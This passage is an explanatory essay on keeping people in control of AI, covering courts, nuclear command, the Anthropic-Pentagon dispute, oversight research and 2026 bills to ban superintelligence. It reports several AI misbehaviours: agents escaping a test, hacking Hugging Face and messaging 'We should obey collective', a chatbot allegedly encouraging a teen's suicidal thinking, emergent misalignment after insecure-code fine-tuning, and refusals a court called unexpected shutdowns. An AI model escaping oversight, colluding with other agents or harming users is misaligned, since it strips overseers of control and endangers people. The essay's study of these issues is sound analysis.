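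A ban on offering AI therapy also misses many of the conversations that worry people. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had killed himself that April, sued OpenAI. They alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thinking over several months and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denied responsibility and said that the chatbot had repeatedly directed him to seek help. A Florida mother had already sued the company Character.AI over her 14-year-old son's death. Raine was using a general chatbot and the Florida boy was talking to fictional characters, and neither company sold its product as therapy. A ban may therefore keep a tested program like Therabot off the market while users keep confiding in untested ones. Lawsuits like these could cover the untested products, because a court can decide whether a company made its chatbot carelessly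 without first deciding whether it was practising therapy.

### Courts

No country has D'Amato's computer judge, but many American courts consult programs that estimate whether a defendant will offend again. One of the best known, COMPAS, uses a questionnaire of up to 137 items. In 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid compared its predictions for 1,000 defendants in Florida with those of people recruited online, who read seven facts about each defendant. COMPAS was correct for 65 per cent of the defendants, the average recruit for about 63 per cent, and the majority vote of a group for about 67 per cent. A formula using only age and the number of previous convictions did as well as COMPAS.

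Zhiyuan Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2020 and found that its design had favored the human participants. The recruits had learned after each guess whether they were right, which a judge setting bail does not. Without that feedback, or with more information to consider, participants did worse than statistical formulas. Neither study tested judges, so the fair conclusion is that simple formulas predict reoffending at least as well as untrained people do, and that neither predicts it well.

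The argument was about fairness as well as accuracy. In 2016 ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, found that COMPAS, a program used to predict reoffending, had rated 45 per cent of black defendants who did not reoffend as higher risk, against 23 per cent of white ones. Its maker replied that black and white defendants with high scores were about equally likely to reoffend. Both claims can be true when the groups reoffend at different rates. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 people in one group will reoffend, and 300 of 1,000 in another. A program flags 60 per cent of the future reoffenders in each group, and 60 per cent of the people it flags do reoffend. It then wrongly flags 40 per cent of those who will not reoffend in the first group, but about 17 per cent in the second.

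| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders flagged | 300 | 180 |
| Others flagged | 200 | 120 |
| Others in the group | 500 | 700 |
| Share of the others wrongly flagged | 40% | 17% |

Nobody can equalise all of these measures unless the groups reoffend at the same rate or the program predicts perfectly. Somebody has to choose which kind of fairness matters more, and Moor wanted people to keep making that sort of choice.

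Rules on judges' use of AI mostly leave the decision to the judge. In 2016 the Supreme Court of Wisconsin let judges consult COMPAS risk scores as long as the scores did not determine the sentence, and it required a written warning about their limits. Guidance for judges in England and Wales makes them personally responsible for anything they produce with AI's help. China's Supreme People's Court set the strictest limit in 2022, when it ruled that AI must not replace judges, however advanced the technology becomes.

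### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, appointed Diella, a computer-generated woman in folk costume, as minister for artificial intelligence. He promised that public tenders would become "100% incorruptible", which made it sound as if Albania had built part of Dubarle's governing machine.

Diella had started that January as a chatbot on the government's website. After the appointment, the German broadcaster DW found the avatar still greeting users there with simple answers. Besmir Semanaj, an IT expert, told DW there was no public evidence of an autonomous decision-maker.

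Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament challenged the presidential decrees behind the appointment of Diella, Albania's virtual minister. The Constitutional Court rejected their request on 8 October 2026, according to Albanian Daily News' *Albania’s Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn ‘Diella’ Appointment* (2026). The majority found that the provisions had no independent legal effect for it to review. Koha Jonë's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e 39 deputetëve të PD për ministren virtuale* (2026) reports that the court also found the provisions had not created a new ministry. The court held that using AI cannot create, transfer or replace public powers or accountability.

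In November 2026 Rama said that the government was ready to start building the new procurement system. According to *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, a government transcript from the Media and Information Agency, Diella, the AI minister, would assemble a file on each business from more than 40 public registers and help to write specifications, calculate price limits and assess bids. People would still make the decisions. On the public evidence, Diella has so far made no decisions about tenders. Rama also said that the share of tenders without competition had fallen from 31 per cent in 2012 to 2.4 per cent the previous year, but Diella did not contribute to that fall.

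If the system is ever built, whoever supplies its data and criteria will have a good deal of influence over the results, and the officials who write its specifications could still take bribes. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reports that prosecutors accuse senior officials at the agency that developed Diella of rigging tenders and taking kickbacks.

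### Nuclear weapons

On 16 November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was the first such commitment that China had made jointly with the United States. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar one in 2022.

Neither country can check whether the other is complying with the Lima statement, which covers only the final decision to use nuclear weapons. Computers may still detect an attack, judge how likely it is to be real and recommend a response. A president with ten minutes to decide might rely on that advice as heavily as a German bank relies on a credit score. American officers stopped two false alarms in 1979 and 1980 because they could compare their screens with separate sensors. If one AI system combined all the sensor readings into a single assessment, officers would have nothing to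 compare it with. A promise to keep the raw readings available would probably be more useful than the Lima statement.

Conventional weapons have looser rules. A 2012 Pentagon directive, revised in 2023, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not require a person to approve each strike. Autonomous weapons can therefore be lawful, which became important in 2026.

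### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The American defence department, which now calls itself the Department of War, has used special versions of Anthropic's Claude since March 2025. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the terms of use always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the department demanded a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two.

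Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a different reason for each. He argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough to conduct autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake might do. He also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Better models would weaken the first objection but strengthen the second, because they could be used to watch more people.

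On 24 February 2026 the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, called these concerns understandable but said no supplier would hold a veto over the department. Three days later, after Anthropic refused again, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain. The department relied on two statutes, so the dispute went to two courts.

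Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and Anthropic had no access to Claude once the department had installed it. The two restrictions were only contract terms, and the company had no technical means of enforcing them. Lin concluded that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism, though the department remained free to choose another supplier.

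On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic also trains restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. A disagreement had also arisen over whether the contract allowed Claude to be used in a military operation already under way. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas's worry about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail. The majority held that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its opinions.

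Both sides claimed to be defending human control. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes Todd Blanche, who headed the Justice Department, as writing that operational control belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company". He has a point, since voters can remove a president but not Amodei. A commander also needs to know beforehand whether a tool will work. But Anthropic only declined to sell its product for two purposes, one of which it thought the product could not yet serve safely, and offered to help the department move to another supplier. It did not ask to approve operations. The majority's best evidence concerned refusals, but Lin found that one incident, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, involved the ordinary commercial model and that the company had worked promptly to fix it.

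Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* summarises the company's argument that American companies could otherwise be punished for refusing the Pentagon's demands. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought on 20 November that the court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, a company that sets its own limit on AI's authority in a military contract risks losing the Pentagon's business, and no American statute sets that limit.

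### Do overseers oversee?

All these rules assume that the person in charge will notice when the machine is wrong. Suppose that a machine errs in a fraction *e* of cases, and that a reviewer catches a fraction *c* of the errors but wrongly overrules a fraction *w* of the correct answers. The final error rate is

*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*w*

Let the reviewer catch half the errors and wrongly overrule 2 per cent of the correct answers. If the machine is wrong 10 per cent of the time, the reviewer cuts the error rate to 6.8 per cent. If the machine is wrong only 1 per cent of the time, the same reviewer raises it to about 2.5 per cent. So a check that helped in one year may do harm a few years later, although nothing about the reviewer has changed. (The formula counts all errors equally. A reviewer who reliably caught the fatal ones would still be worth having.)

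In practice, *c* depends heavily on the machine. In a 2023 study, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. Inexperienced radiologists were right about 80 per cent of the time when the suggested rating was correct and about 20 per cent of the time when it was wrong. The accuracy of very experienced radiologists fell from 82 to 46 per cent. All of them had the training, the authority and the image in front of them, which is more than Article 14 would guarantee.

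Many people who oversee a program's decisions have little time to review them. Polish job centres used a program to sort unemployed people into three groups, and clerks could change the result but did so in fewer than one case in 100. In April 2024, *+972 Magazine* quoted Israeli intelligence officers who said they had spent about 20 seconds on each person that a program called Lavender marked as a target in Gaza. The Israeli army replied that its analysts had to examine every target independently.

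Ben Green studied 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and argued in 2022 that such rules can make matters worse. He said they reassure the public about a system that nobody is really checking, and shift the blame from the people who bought it to the clerk who used it. He wanted agencies to show in advance that a system was suitable and that its overseers could do what the policy required.

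People do not always defer, though. In 2011 Kentucky began requiring judges to consider a risk score before setting bail. Megan Stevenson found that the change altered release rates only slightly, and that judges drifted back towards their old habits within a few years. Doctors can resist advice too. In a 2024 experiment by Ethan Goh and colleagues, doctors who could consult GPT-4 about difficult cases did hardly better than doctors who could not, while GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. The result bears on the question Microsoft's diagnostic trial left open, and it is not encouraging for either side, because some overseers follow bad advice and others ignore good advice.

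Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined 106 experiments in 2024 and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than whichever of the two was better alone. Working together tended to improve results when the person was the stronger partner and to worsen them when the machine was. Few of the experimenters gave much thought to how to divide the work between person and machine, which can matter more than how vigilant people are.

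Breast screening in Sweden is the best counterexample. Radiologists there normally read every scan twice. In a trial of about 80,000 women, an AI system sorted half the women's scans by risk, and most of those scans then got a single reading. Radiologists still decided whom to call back. In 2023 Kristina Lång and colleagues reported that screening with AI found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.1 without it, with 44 per cent fewer readings. The system was used to direct radiologists' limited attention to the scans that needed it, rather than to give them an answer to check.

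Employers can also test the overseers. Airport scanners insert images of weapons into X-rays of harmless bags, so that screeners stay alert and managers know how many they miss. A benefits office or a court could similarly insert deliberately wrong recommendations. Few oversight rules require such tests, and without some measurement of this kind, *c* and *w* remain unknown.

### Losing influence without a handover

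A rule that reserves a decision for people protects only that decision. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argued that people could lose their influence over society through a long series of changes that each looked sensible. They argued that this could happen even if no machine sought power.

The paper argues that institutions serve people partly because they need them. Voters and customers make demands, but governments also need taxpayers, clerks and soldiers, and companies need workers and buyers. As machines take over this work, institutions lose less by neglecting people. A government funded by taxes on automated companies has less to fear from unhappy citizens, and a company that insists on human managers may lose to one that does not. Changes in one area also speed up changes in another, for example when automated companies use their wealth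 to lobby for looser rules.

Chile's striking truck owners could force Allende to bargain in 1972 because he had too few loyal drivers. A government with its own driverless trucks could have let the strike continue without bargaining.

Wiener had worried about the master who no longer needs subordinates, and Kulveit and colleagues describe how a whole society might gradually reach that point. Suppose a ministry automates a tenth of its remaining work every year, while a person signs every important decision. After 20 years it needs about 12 per cent of its original staff. All the signatures may be genuine, but far fewer people are left who could refuse an order, and they have less practice in doing the work themselves.

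One reply is that people would still own the companies and elect the government. They could tax automated firms heavily and share the proceeds, and obedient machines could help ordinary citizens keep track of officials. Kulveit and colleagues answer that property and votes are only as strong as the institutions that enforce them, and those institutions would be changing too. This casts doubt on the reply but does not show that the institutions would fail.

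Oil-rich countries offer some evidence, because their governments can raise money without taxing much human work. Several Gulf monarchies have used oil income to avoid sharing power. Norway, which was a democracy long before it found oil, has remained one. The comparison suggests that strong institutions can survive if they are established before the government stops depending on its people for money. But Norway still needed Norwegians as teachers, police officers and soldiers, so its experience does not test the full argument.

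The other weakness is that nobody has measured the decline the paper predicts. It proposes that researchers start, for instance by tracking how much economic value comes from AI and how much from human labour.

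## Proposals to stop at tools, 2023 to 2026

Rules that reserve a decision for people do not stop companies from building a machine that could make that decision and every other one. From 2023, a growing number of scientists and politicians wanted to limit the machines themselves.

The first widely noticed demand was only for a delay. In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, an American charity concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 1,000 people signed, including Elon Musk and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Senator Bernie Sanders's office. If the laboratories refused, the signatories wanted governments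 to "step in and institute a moratorium". No leading laboratory paused, no government stepped in, and Musk started his own AI company that year.

### Aguirre's three properties

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who helped found the institute, wanted a lasting limit. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) describes AGI as a combination of three properties: autonomy, generality, and intelligence, meaning competence at intellectual tasks. People have all three, so a machine that matched the best of them in all three could replace people outright. Aguirre would allow systems with one or two of the properties, with stricter rules for those with two, and bar systems with all three, which he calls keeping the gates closed.

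Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future*, the web version of his chapter on what to build instead, lists AlphaGo among the least troublesome systems. His definitions also suggest where two newer systems belong:

| System | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence | Likely treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | Low | Low | Superhuman at Go | Few restrictions |
| Waymo's self-driving car | High | Low | High at driving | Allowed, with guarantees about what it does on the road |
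| GPT-6 Astra working as an agent | High | High | High in many fields | At or near the closed gate |

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said Astra might be powerful enough to count as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*. But Astra has much less autonomy in a plain chat window. The same model could therefore fall on either side of the gate, depending on what its customers connect it to, and they have good commercial reasons to connect it to a lot.

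Partly for this reason, a rule about the three properties would not be enough, so Aguirre also wants hard caps on computing power. He would limit training to 10²⁷ operations, about 3,000 times what GPT-3 needed, and a running system to 10²⁰ operations a second, roughly the capacity of 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The second cap is meant to stop a system from working too fast for people to follow, which was Wiener's worry in 1960.

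The speed cap looks too loose for that. A language model performs about two operations per weight for each token it writes, so a model with a trillion weights could write 50 million tokens a second before reaching the cap. A thousand copies writing 100 tokens a second each would reach only 0.2% of it. In July 2026 about a thousand OpenAI agents escaped from a test and broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If those agents ran on a model with roughly a trillion weights, the speed cap would not have stopped them.

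Aguirre's other measures do not depend on counting operations. Developers of systems with all three properties would be liable for any harm, even if they had been careful, while developers of more limited systems could be exempt from this rule. He also wants developers to state the probability that an autonomous system will exceed its permitted scope and to justify the number, ideally with a mathematical proof, for instance that a person can always shut the program down. Parnas's objection applies here, since someone has to specify exactly what the program must do before anyone can prove that it does it. "A person can shut it down" is fairly easy to define for a program on one computer, but much harder for one that can copy itself to another.

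### Bengio's Scientist AI

Aguirre would permit very capable systems that only answer questions. Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in the field, has proposed a design for such a system, called "Scientist AI". He and his colleagues described it in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* in February 2025, and in June he announced a non-profit, LawZero, to develop it.

An ordinary language model learns to continue what people write, and people write to persuade, please and get what they want. Scientist AI would treat a sentence in its training text as evidence about the world and about the person who wrote it, without assuming it is true. One part of the system would generate theories to explain the evidence, and the other would use them to estimate how likely an answer is to be true.

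It would keep several theories in play, which matters when the likeliest one is wrong. Suppose an agent that runs a chemical plant wants to open a valve. One theory of the plant has a probability of 80 per cent and implies a 1 per cent risk of an explosion. Another has a probability of 20 per cent and implies a 50 per cent risk. A system that relied on the likelier theory would report a risk of 1 per cent. Scientist AI would combine the two:

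0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 50% = 10.8%

Bengio wants to use such estimates to block other systems' dangerous actions, as well as to help scientists form and test hypotheses.

The main doubt is whether a system like this would stay free of goals. Its owner could ask which action is most likely to double the company's profits, carry out the answer, report the result and ask again. The owner and the program would then form an agent together, even though nobody had changed the program. A developer could make the program refuse such questions, but whoever controls the program can remove the refusal. The tool Karnofsky proposed in 2012 had the same weakness.

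A system might also acquire goals through training. Suppose it forecasts whether a bank will fail, and depositors read the forecast. If it gives a high probability, they withdraw their money and the bank fails; if it gives a low one, they stay and the bank survives. Either forecast comes true, so a system trained for accuracy could learn to prefer whichever outcome it can bring about more reliably. Developers could avoid this by scoring only forecasts that nobody had acted on. They would still have to find out whether a large network had learned only the intended task. When researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code, it also began to give harmful answers to some questions unrelated to code.

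### The statement of October 2025

The Future of Life Institute tried again on 22 October 2025 with a much shorter text, the Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". An introductory note describes superintelligence as AI that far outperforms all people at essentially all intellectual tasks, so the statement would not prohibit AlphaFold or the chatbots of the time.

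Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of neural networks, signed it, as did Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak. Political opponents also signed, including Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. More than 100,000 people eventually added their names.

It is hard to see how scientists could agree that a machine is controllable when nobody has been allowed to build it. They could study weaker systems, but a method that controls a weak system may fail on a stronger one that can recognise the method. Wiener had the same trouble finding an expert on atomic war. Supporters can fairly answer that this is a reason for caution, and that whoever wants to build the machine should have to prove it can be controlled. Still, the prohibition is close to permanent, because the first condition for lifting it may be impossible to meet.

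### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

On 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI released Astra, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas announced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence. The announcement from Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, gives the July incident as a main reason. In that incident, agents exchanged tens of thousands of messages, one of which read "We should obey collective", and OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach.

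Sanders and Casar changed their definition of superintelligence within weeks. Their first summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defined it as a system whose abilities "match or exceed" those of people across a broad range of tasks, or one that could easily be modified to do so. That definition covers AGI, and arguably Astra. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that the bill they introduced on 23 September covers a system that outperforms humans in most domains or tasks. The bill also covers any system that can devise and carry out a plan to destroy humanity or strip people of their power.

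The bill further prohibits any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning one that "could lead to" superintelligence. It lists six. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) between them describe these five:

- the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research
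- the ability to get round restrictions and hack into computers
- the capacity to help somebody design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- the capacity to deceive people
- the capacity to modify its own functions

Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of these traits. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the sponsors call the corporate death penalty.

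The bill would also immediately pause work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations, the threshold at which the EU's AI Act imposes extra duties. This separate pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued rules. Companies would then need a charter, and would have to submit their plans before development and get approval before release.

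The bill has not become law. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, thought it unlikely to pass a Republican Congress that had failed to agree on much milder rules. Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, reports that legislators in Britain also have a bill against superintelligence.

### Would it ban existing AI?

Del Schlangen argued in *Reason*, a libertarian magazine, that the bill would criminalize current AI because of what future AI might do. The sponsors had announced that current models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get around restrictions to hack into computers, and both abilities are on their list. Schlangen wrote that one could dispute whether a model "greatly" accelerates research, but that "automate" needs no such qualifier.

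This is right about the wording, and the sponsors may not mind. In their summary, the new department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, so they evidently expected some to be found. But developers do not yet know how to reliably remove a general model's hacking skills while keeping its programming skills. Schlangen also pointed out that the penalties cover reckless violations as well as deliberate ones, which would worry a developer who cannot find out what a model can do until after training it.

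The list also covers some narrow systems. The drug-design program that generated designs for nerve agents in 2022 could help someone make a chemical weapon, but could do nothing outside chemistry. Read literally, the bill would forbid a laboratory to possess it. There may be good reasons to control such a program, but they have nothing to do with the danger of superintelligence.

In November, Casar suggested a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, which then does the same. The original bill uses the term once and never defines it. The worry is that progress would accelerate. If the first improvement takes a year and each one doubles the speed of research, the second takes six months, the third takes three, and all the improvements after the first fit into one more year. But if each improvement is also twice as hard to find as the last, the two effects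 cancel, and progress continues at one improvement a year.

GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* reports that by August 2026, AI systems were completing 26 per cent of Anthropic's research and development work with only high-level supervision, up from 1 per cent five months earlier. Hinton, Bengio and scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic warned in September that automating AI research could set off an intelligence explosion (Stan, 2026, *The window for action may close*). A law against recursive self-improvement would target the step that worries them most. It would also have to specify how much AI help a human researcher may accept, when programmers at these companies already use AI for most of their work.

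### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think the whole approach starts from a mistaken picture of AI. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published in April 2025, they compare it with electricity. Factory owners needed about 40 years to benefit fully from electric motors, because they first had to redesign their buildings and reorganise the work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread at a similar pace, slowed by habit, regulation and the need to prove it safe for each use. Even if a model's abilities jump in a month, its power over the world depends on what people let it do, and they can decide that one use at a time.

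"AI as Normal Technology" also questions whether anyone can make a model safe without outside safeguards. A request for a persuasive email looks the same whether the sender is a charity or a fraudster, so the best defences are often spam filters and banks' checks on unusual payments. The paper recommends a general policy of resilience, which means strengthening society's ability to absorb harm from any source instead of trying to prevent a capability from existing. It argues that drastic limits would make matters worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. If a ban left powerful models in the hands of a few licensed companies, one leak or one bad decision could do far more damage, and defenders of computer systems might have worse tools than attackers.

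This is the most serious alternative to a generality limit because it does not depend on AI being weak or harmless. Evidence from most of the economy also supports it, since businesses there have been slow to give agents real work.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument fits the AI companies much less well. These companies invent the technology, decide how to use it and have little to reorganise, so the usual delay between invention and use almost disappears. The July incident happened inside OpenAI's own testing, where no customer, regulator or insurer had a chance to slow anything down. Resilience helped only in that Hugging Face had to cope with the attack. Narayanan and Kapoor could rightly reply that the failure was one of ordinary security, which engineers know how to improve, and that no machine seized power. But their argument relies on people having time to adapt, which automated research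 could take away.

### The cost of waiting

A ban might also lead to deaths that AI could have prevented. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that powerful AI could bring 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years. About 60 million people die each year. If such progress prevented a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay would mean about 6 million more deaths.

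Aguirre accepts that curing every disease would take longer without AGI, and calls this "a real cost". He answers that the world already has biologists and chemists, who could do a great deal more with powerful tools. Any further benefit from AGI could still come later, whereas a disaster would be final. He writes that "almost everyone" would still get the benefits after a delay, though this excludes people who die in the meantime.

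In a population of about 8 billion, the 6 million deaths from a year's delay are equivalent to a 0.075 per cent chance that everyone dies. On these assumptions, the delay saves more lives than it loses, on average, if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than 0.075 percentage points, which is a small reduction for anyone who takes the risk seriously. The calculation counts only people alive now. It also assumes that the delay makes the world safer, but a year in which nobody learned how to control AI would merely postpone the danger.

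The loss to medicine would depend on which systems the limit covers. All of these proposals would allow AlphaFold. A diagnostic program such as MAI-DxO, which runs on general models, could probably operate under Aguirre's scheme as long as a doctor made the decisions. Under the Sanders bill, it would lose those models if they had even one of the listed traits. Casar has said the bill would not pause all AI, and is enthusiastic about medical breakthroughs, but the bill's list of traits makes no exception for hospitals.

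### Rivalry between states

In September 2026, President Trump said that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and that the United States was well ahead of China and would stay there. If a superintelligent machine gave its owner a decisive military advantage, a country that stopped at tools while its rival continued would have to trust that rival with its safety.

Aguirre replies that a race between the two countries would decide only which of them superintelligence "gets first". He thinks neither could control the result. The disagreement is therefore about a probability. Suppose a government values winning at 10, an agreement that both sides stop at 3, and a loss of control at −100. If the chance of losing control is *p*, racing against a rival that has stopped is worth

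10(1 − *p*) − 100*p* = 10 − 110*p*

This is more than 3 only if *p* is below about 6 per cent. A government that puts the risk higher should prefer the agreement, provided it can tell whether the other side is keeping it.

If a country stops alone, however, its rival may still build the machine and lose control of it. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longstanding critic of the AI companies, objects to the bill partly for this reason. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), he accepts that the country may need a temporary pause, perhaps for several years, and certainly needs an AI agency, but he opposes a "permanent, unilateral ban". The bill does tell the government to seek international agreements, but the American pause would start without waiting for them. Trump's boast slightly weakens his own objection, because if the United States really is far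 ahead, it could pause for about as long as its lead lasts without falling behind.

Even strategists who want the United States to win see some use in preparing for an agreement. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, summarises a paper by RAND, the research organisation that employed some of AI's founders. The paper argues that the route to superintelligence is too uncertain for anyone to know the best policy, and recommends spending money now to keep every option open, including on technology to verify a possible agreement.

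### Where to draw the line

A fixed limit on computing power gets weaker every year. Researchers at Epoch AI, which studies trends in the field, estimated in 2024 that the computing needed to train a language model to a given standard halves about every eight months. At that rate, the requirement falls by a factor of 64 in four years, so an ability that takes 10²⁷ operations today would then take about 1.6 × 10²⁵, far below Aguirre's cap. A government could keep lowering the cap, but each reduction would restrict smaller companies and more harmless work.

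A limit on abilities does not weaken in this way. But inspectors can measure an ability only after somebody has built a system that has it, and by then the weights may have been stolen. The limit also requires a list of human tasks and a way to count them, and researchers have not agreed on either.

Supporters of a ban answer that the law copes with unclear boundaries in other areas, and that the physical side of AI is unusually easy to police. Only a handful of companies make the specialised chips, and Aguirre wants them to build limits into the hardware, as phone makers build in security features. Such limits would work best against the largest training runs, which need tens of thousands of chips at one or a few sites, but would do nothing about models whose weights are already public.

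Sanders had proposed a blunter measure with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez in March 2026. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI. Inspectors could easily spot a building that uses as much electricity as a town. But the same building might be used to design drugs or store photographs, so the moratorium would limit both narrow and general systems.

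### What the public and the developers say

Americans mostly favour caution. The Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 adults in autumn 2025, and 64 per cent thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proved safe and controllable, or ever. Only 5 per cent supported fast development without regulation. The institute was campaigning for a ban at the time, and the 64 per cent includes both people who would wait and people who would never build it. A Gallup survey that year is more convincing, because Gallup's partner was a group that wants the United States to win the technological competition with China. It found that 80 per cent wanted the government to keep safety rules even if AI developed more slowly. But people who accept slower development would not necessarily support a prohibition, since giving up a kind of AI altogether is a larger sacrifice.

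The heads of several AI companies say they would slow down if everyone did. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew other countries and companies were pausing too, and Amodei took a similar position in February. Musk has said he would slow AI down if he could. These promises don't require the companies to do anything until others slow down too, but they suggest that the companies would resist an agreement among governments less than a national ban. Casar noted that people in the industry had objected to a compulsory American pause without an international agreement.

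Some of their employees went further. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed the bill because superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong". Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who was speaking for himself, thought an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the present course. The Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns on the same dangers, praised the bill's sponsors but withheld its endorsement. Its head, Brendan Steinhauser, wanted a more measured approach and an enforceable agreement with China.

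### The Fields medallists

None of these limits would address the complaint that 25 Fields Medal winners, including Terence Tao, made in a declaration of 11 September 2026. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, they objected to the way AI companies were using famous open problems as benchmarks. They accepted that AI could now solve major problems, but said that solving problems is only a proxy for the real goal of mathematics, understanding, and that the companies' pursuit of the proxy was harming the subject.

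This is a criticism of an objective, much like Wiener's criticism of the bottle factory. For centuries, proving a great theorem usually required a mathematician to understand something new, so counting theorems was a fair way to measure progress. But a machine can raise the count with a correct proof that teaches nobody anything.

The companies can reply that a proof is worth having even before people understand it, and that the same model can help explain it. But explanations are much harder to score than proofs, and Lean cannot check whether a reader has understood. A theorem prover that did only mathematics would easily pass Aguirre's gates, but the medallists would have the same complaint about it if its makers used it only to collect famous results.
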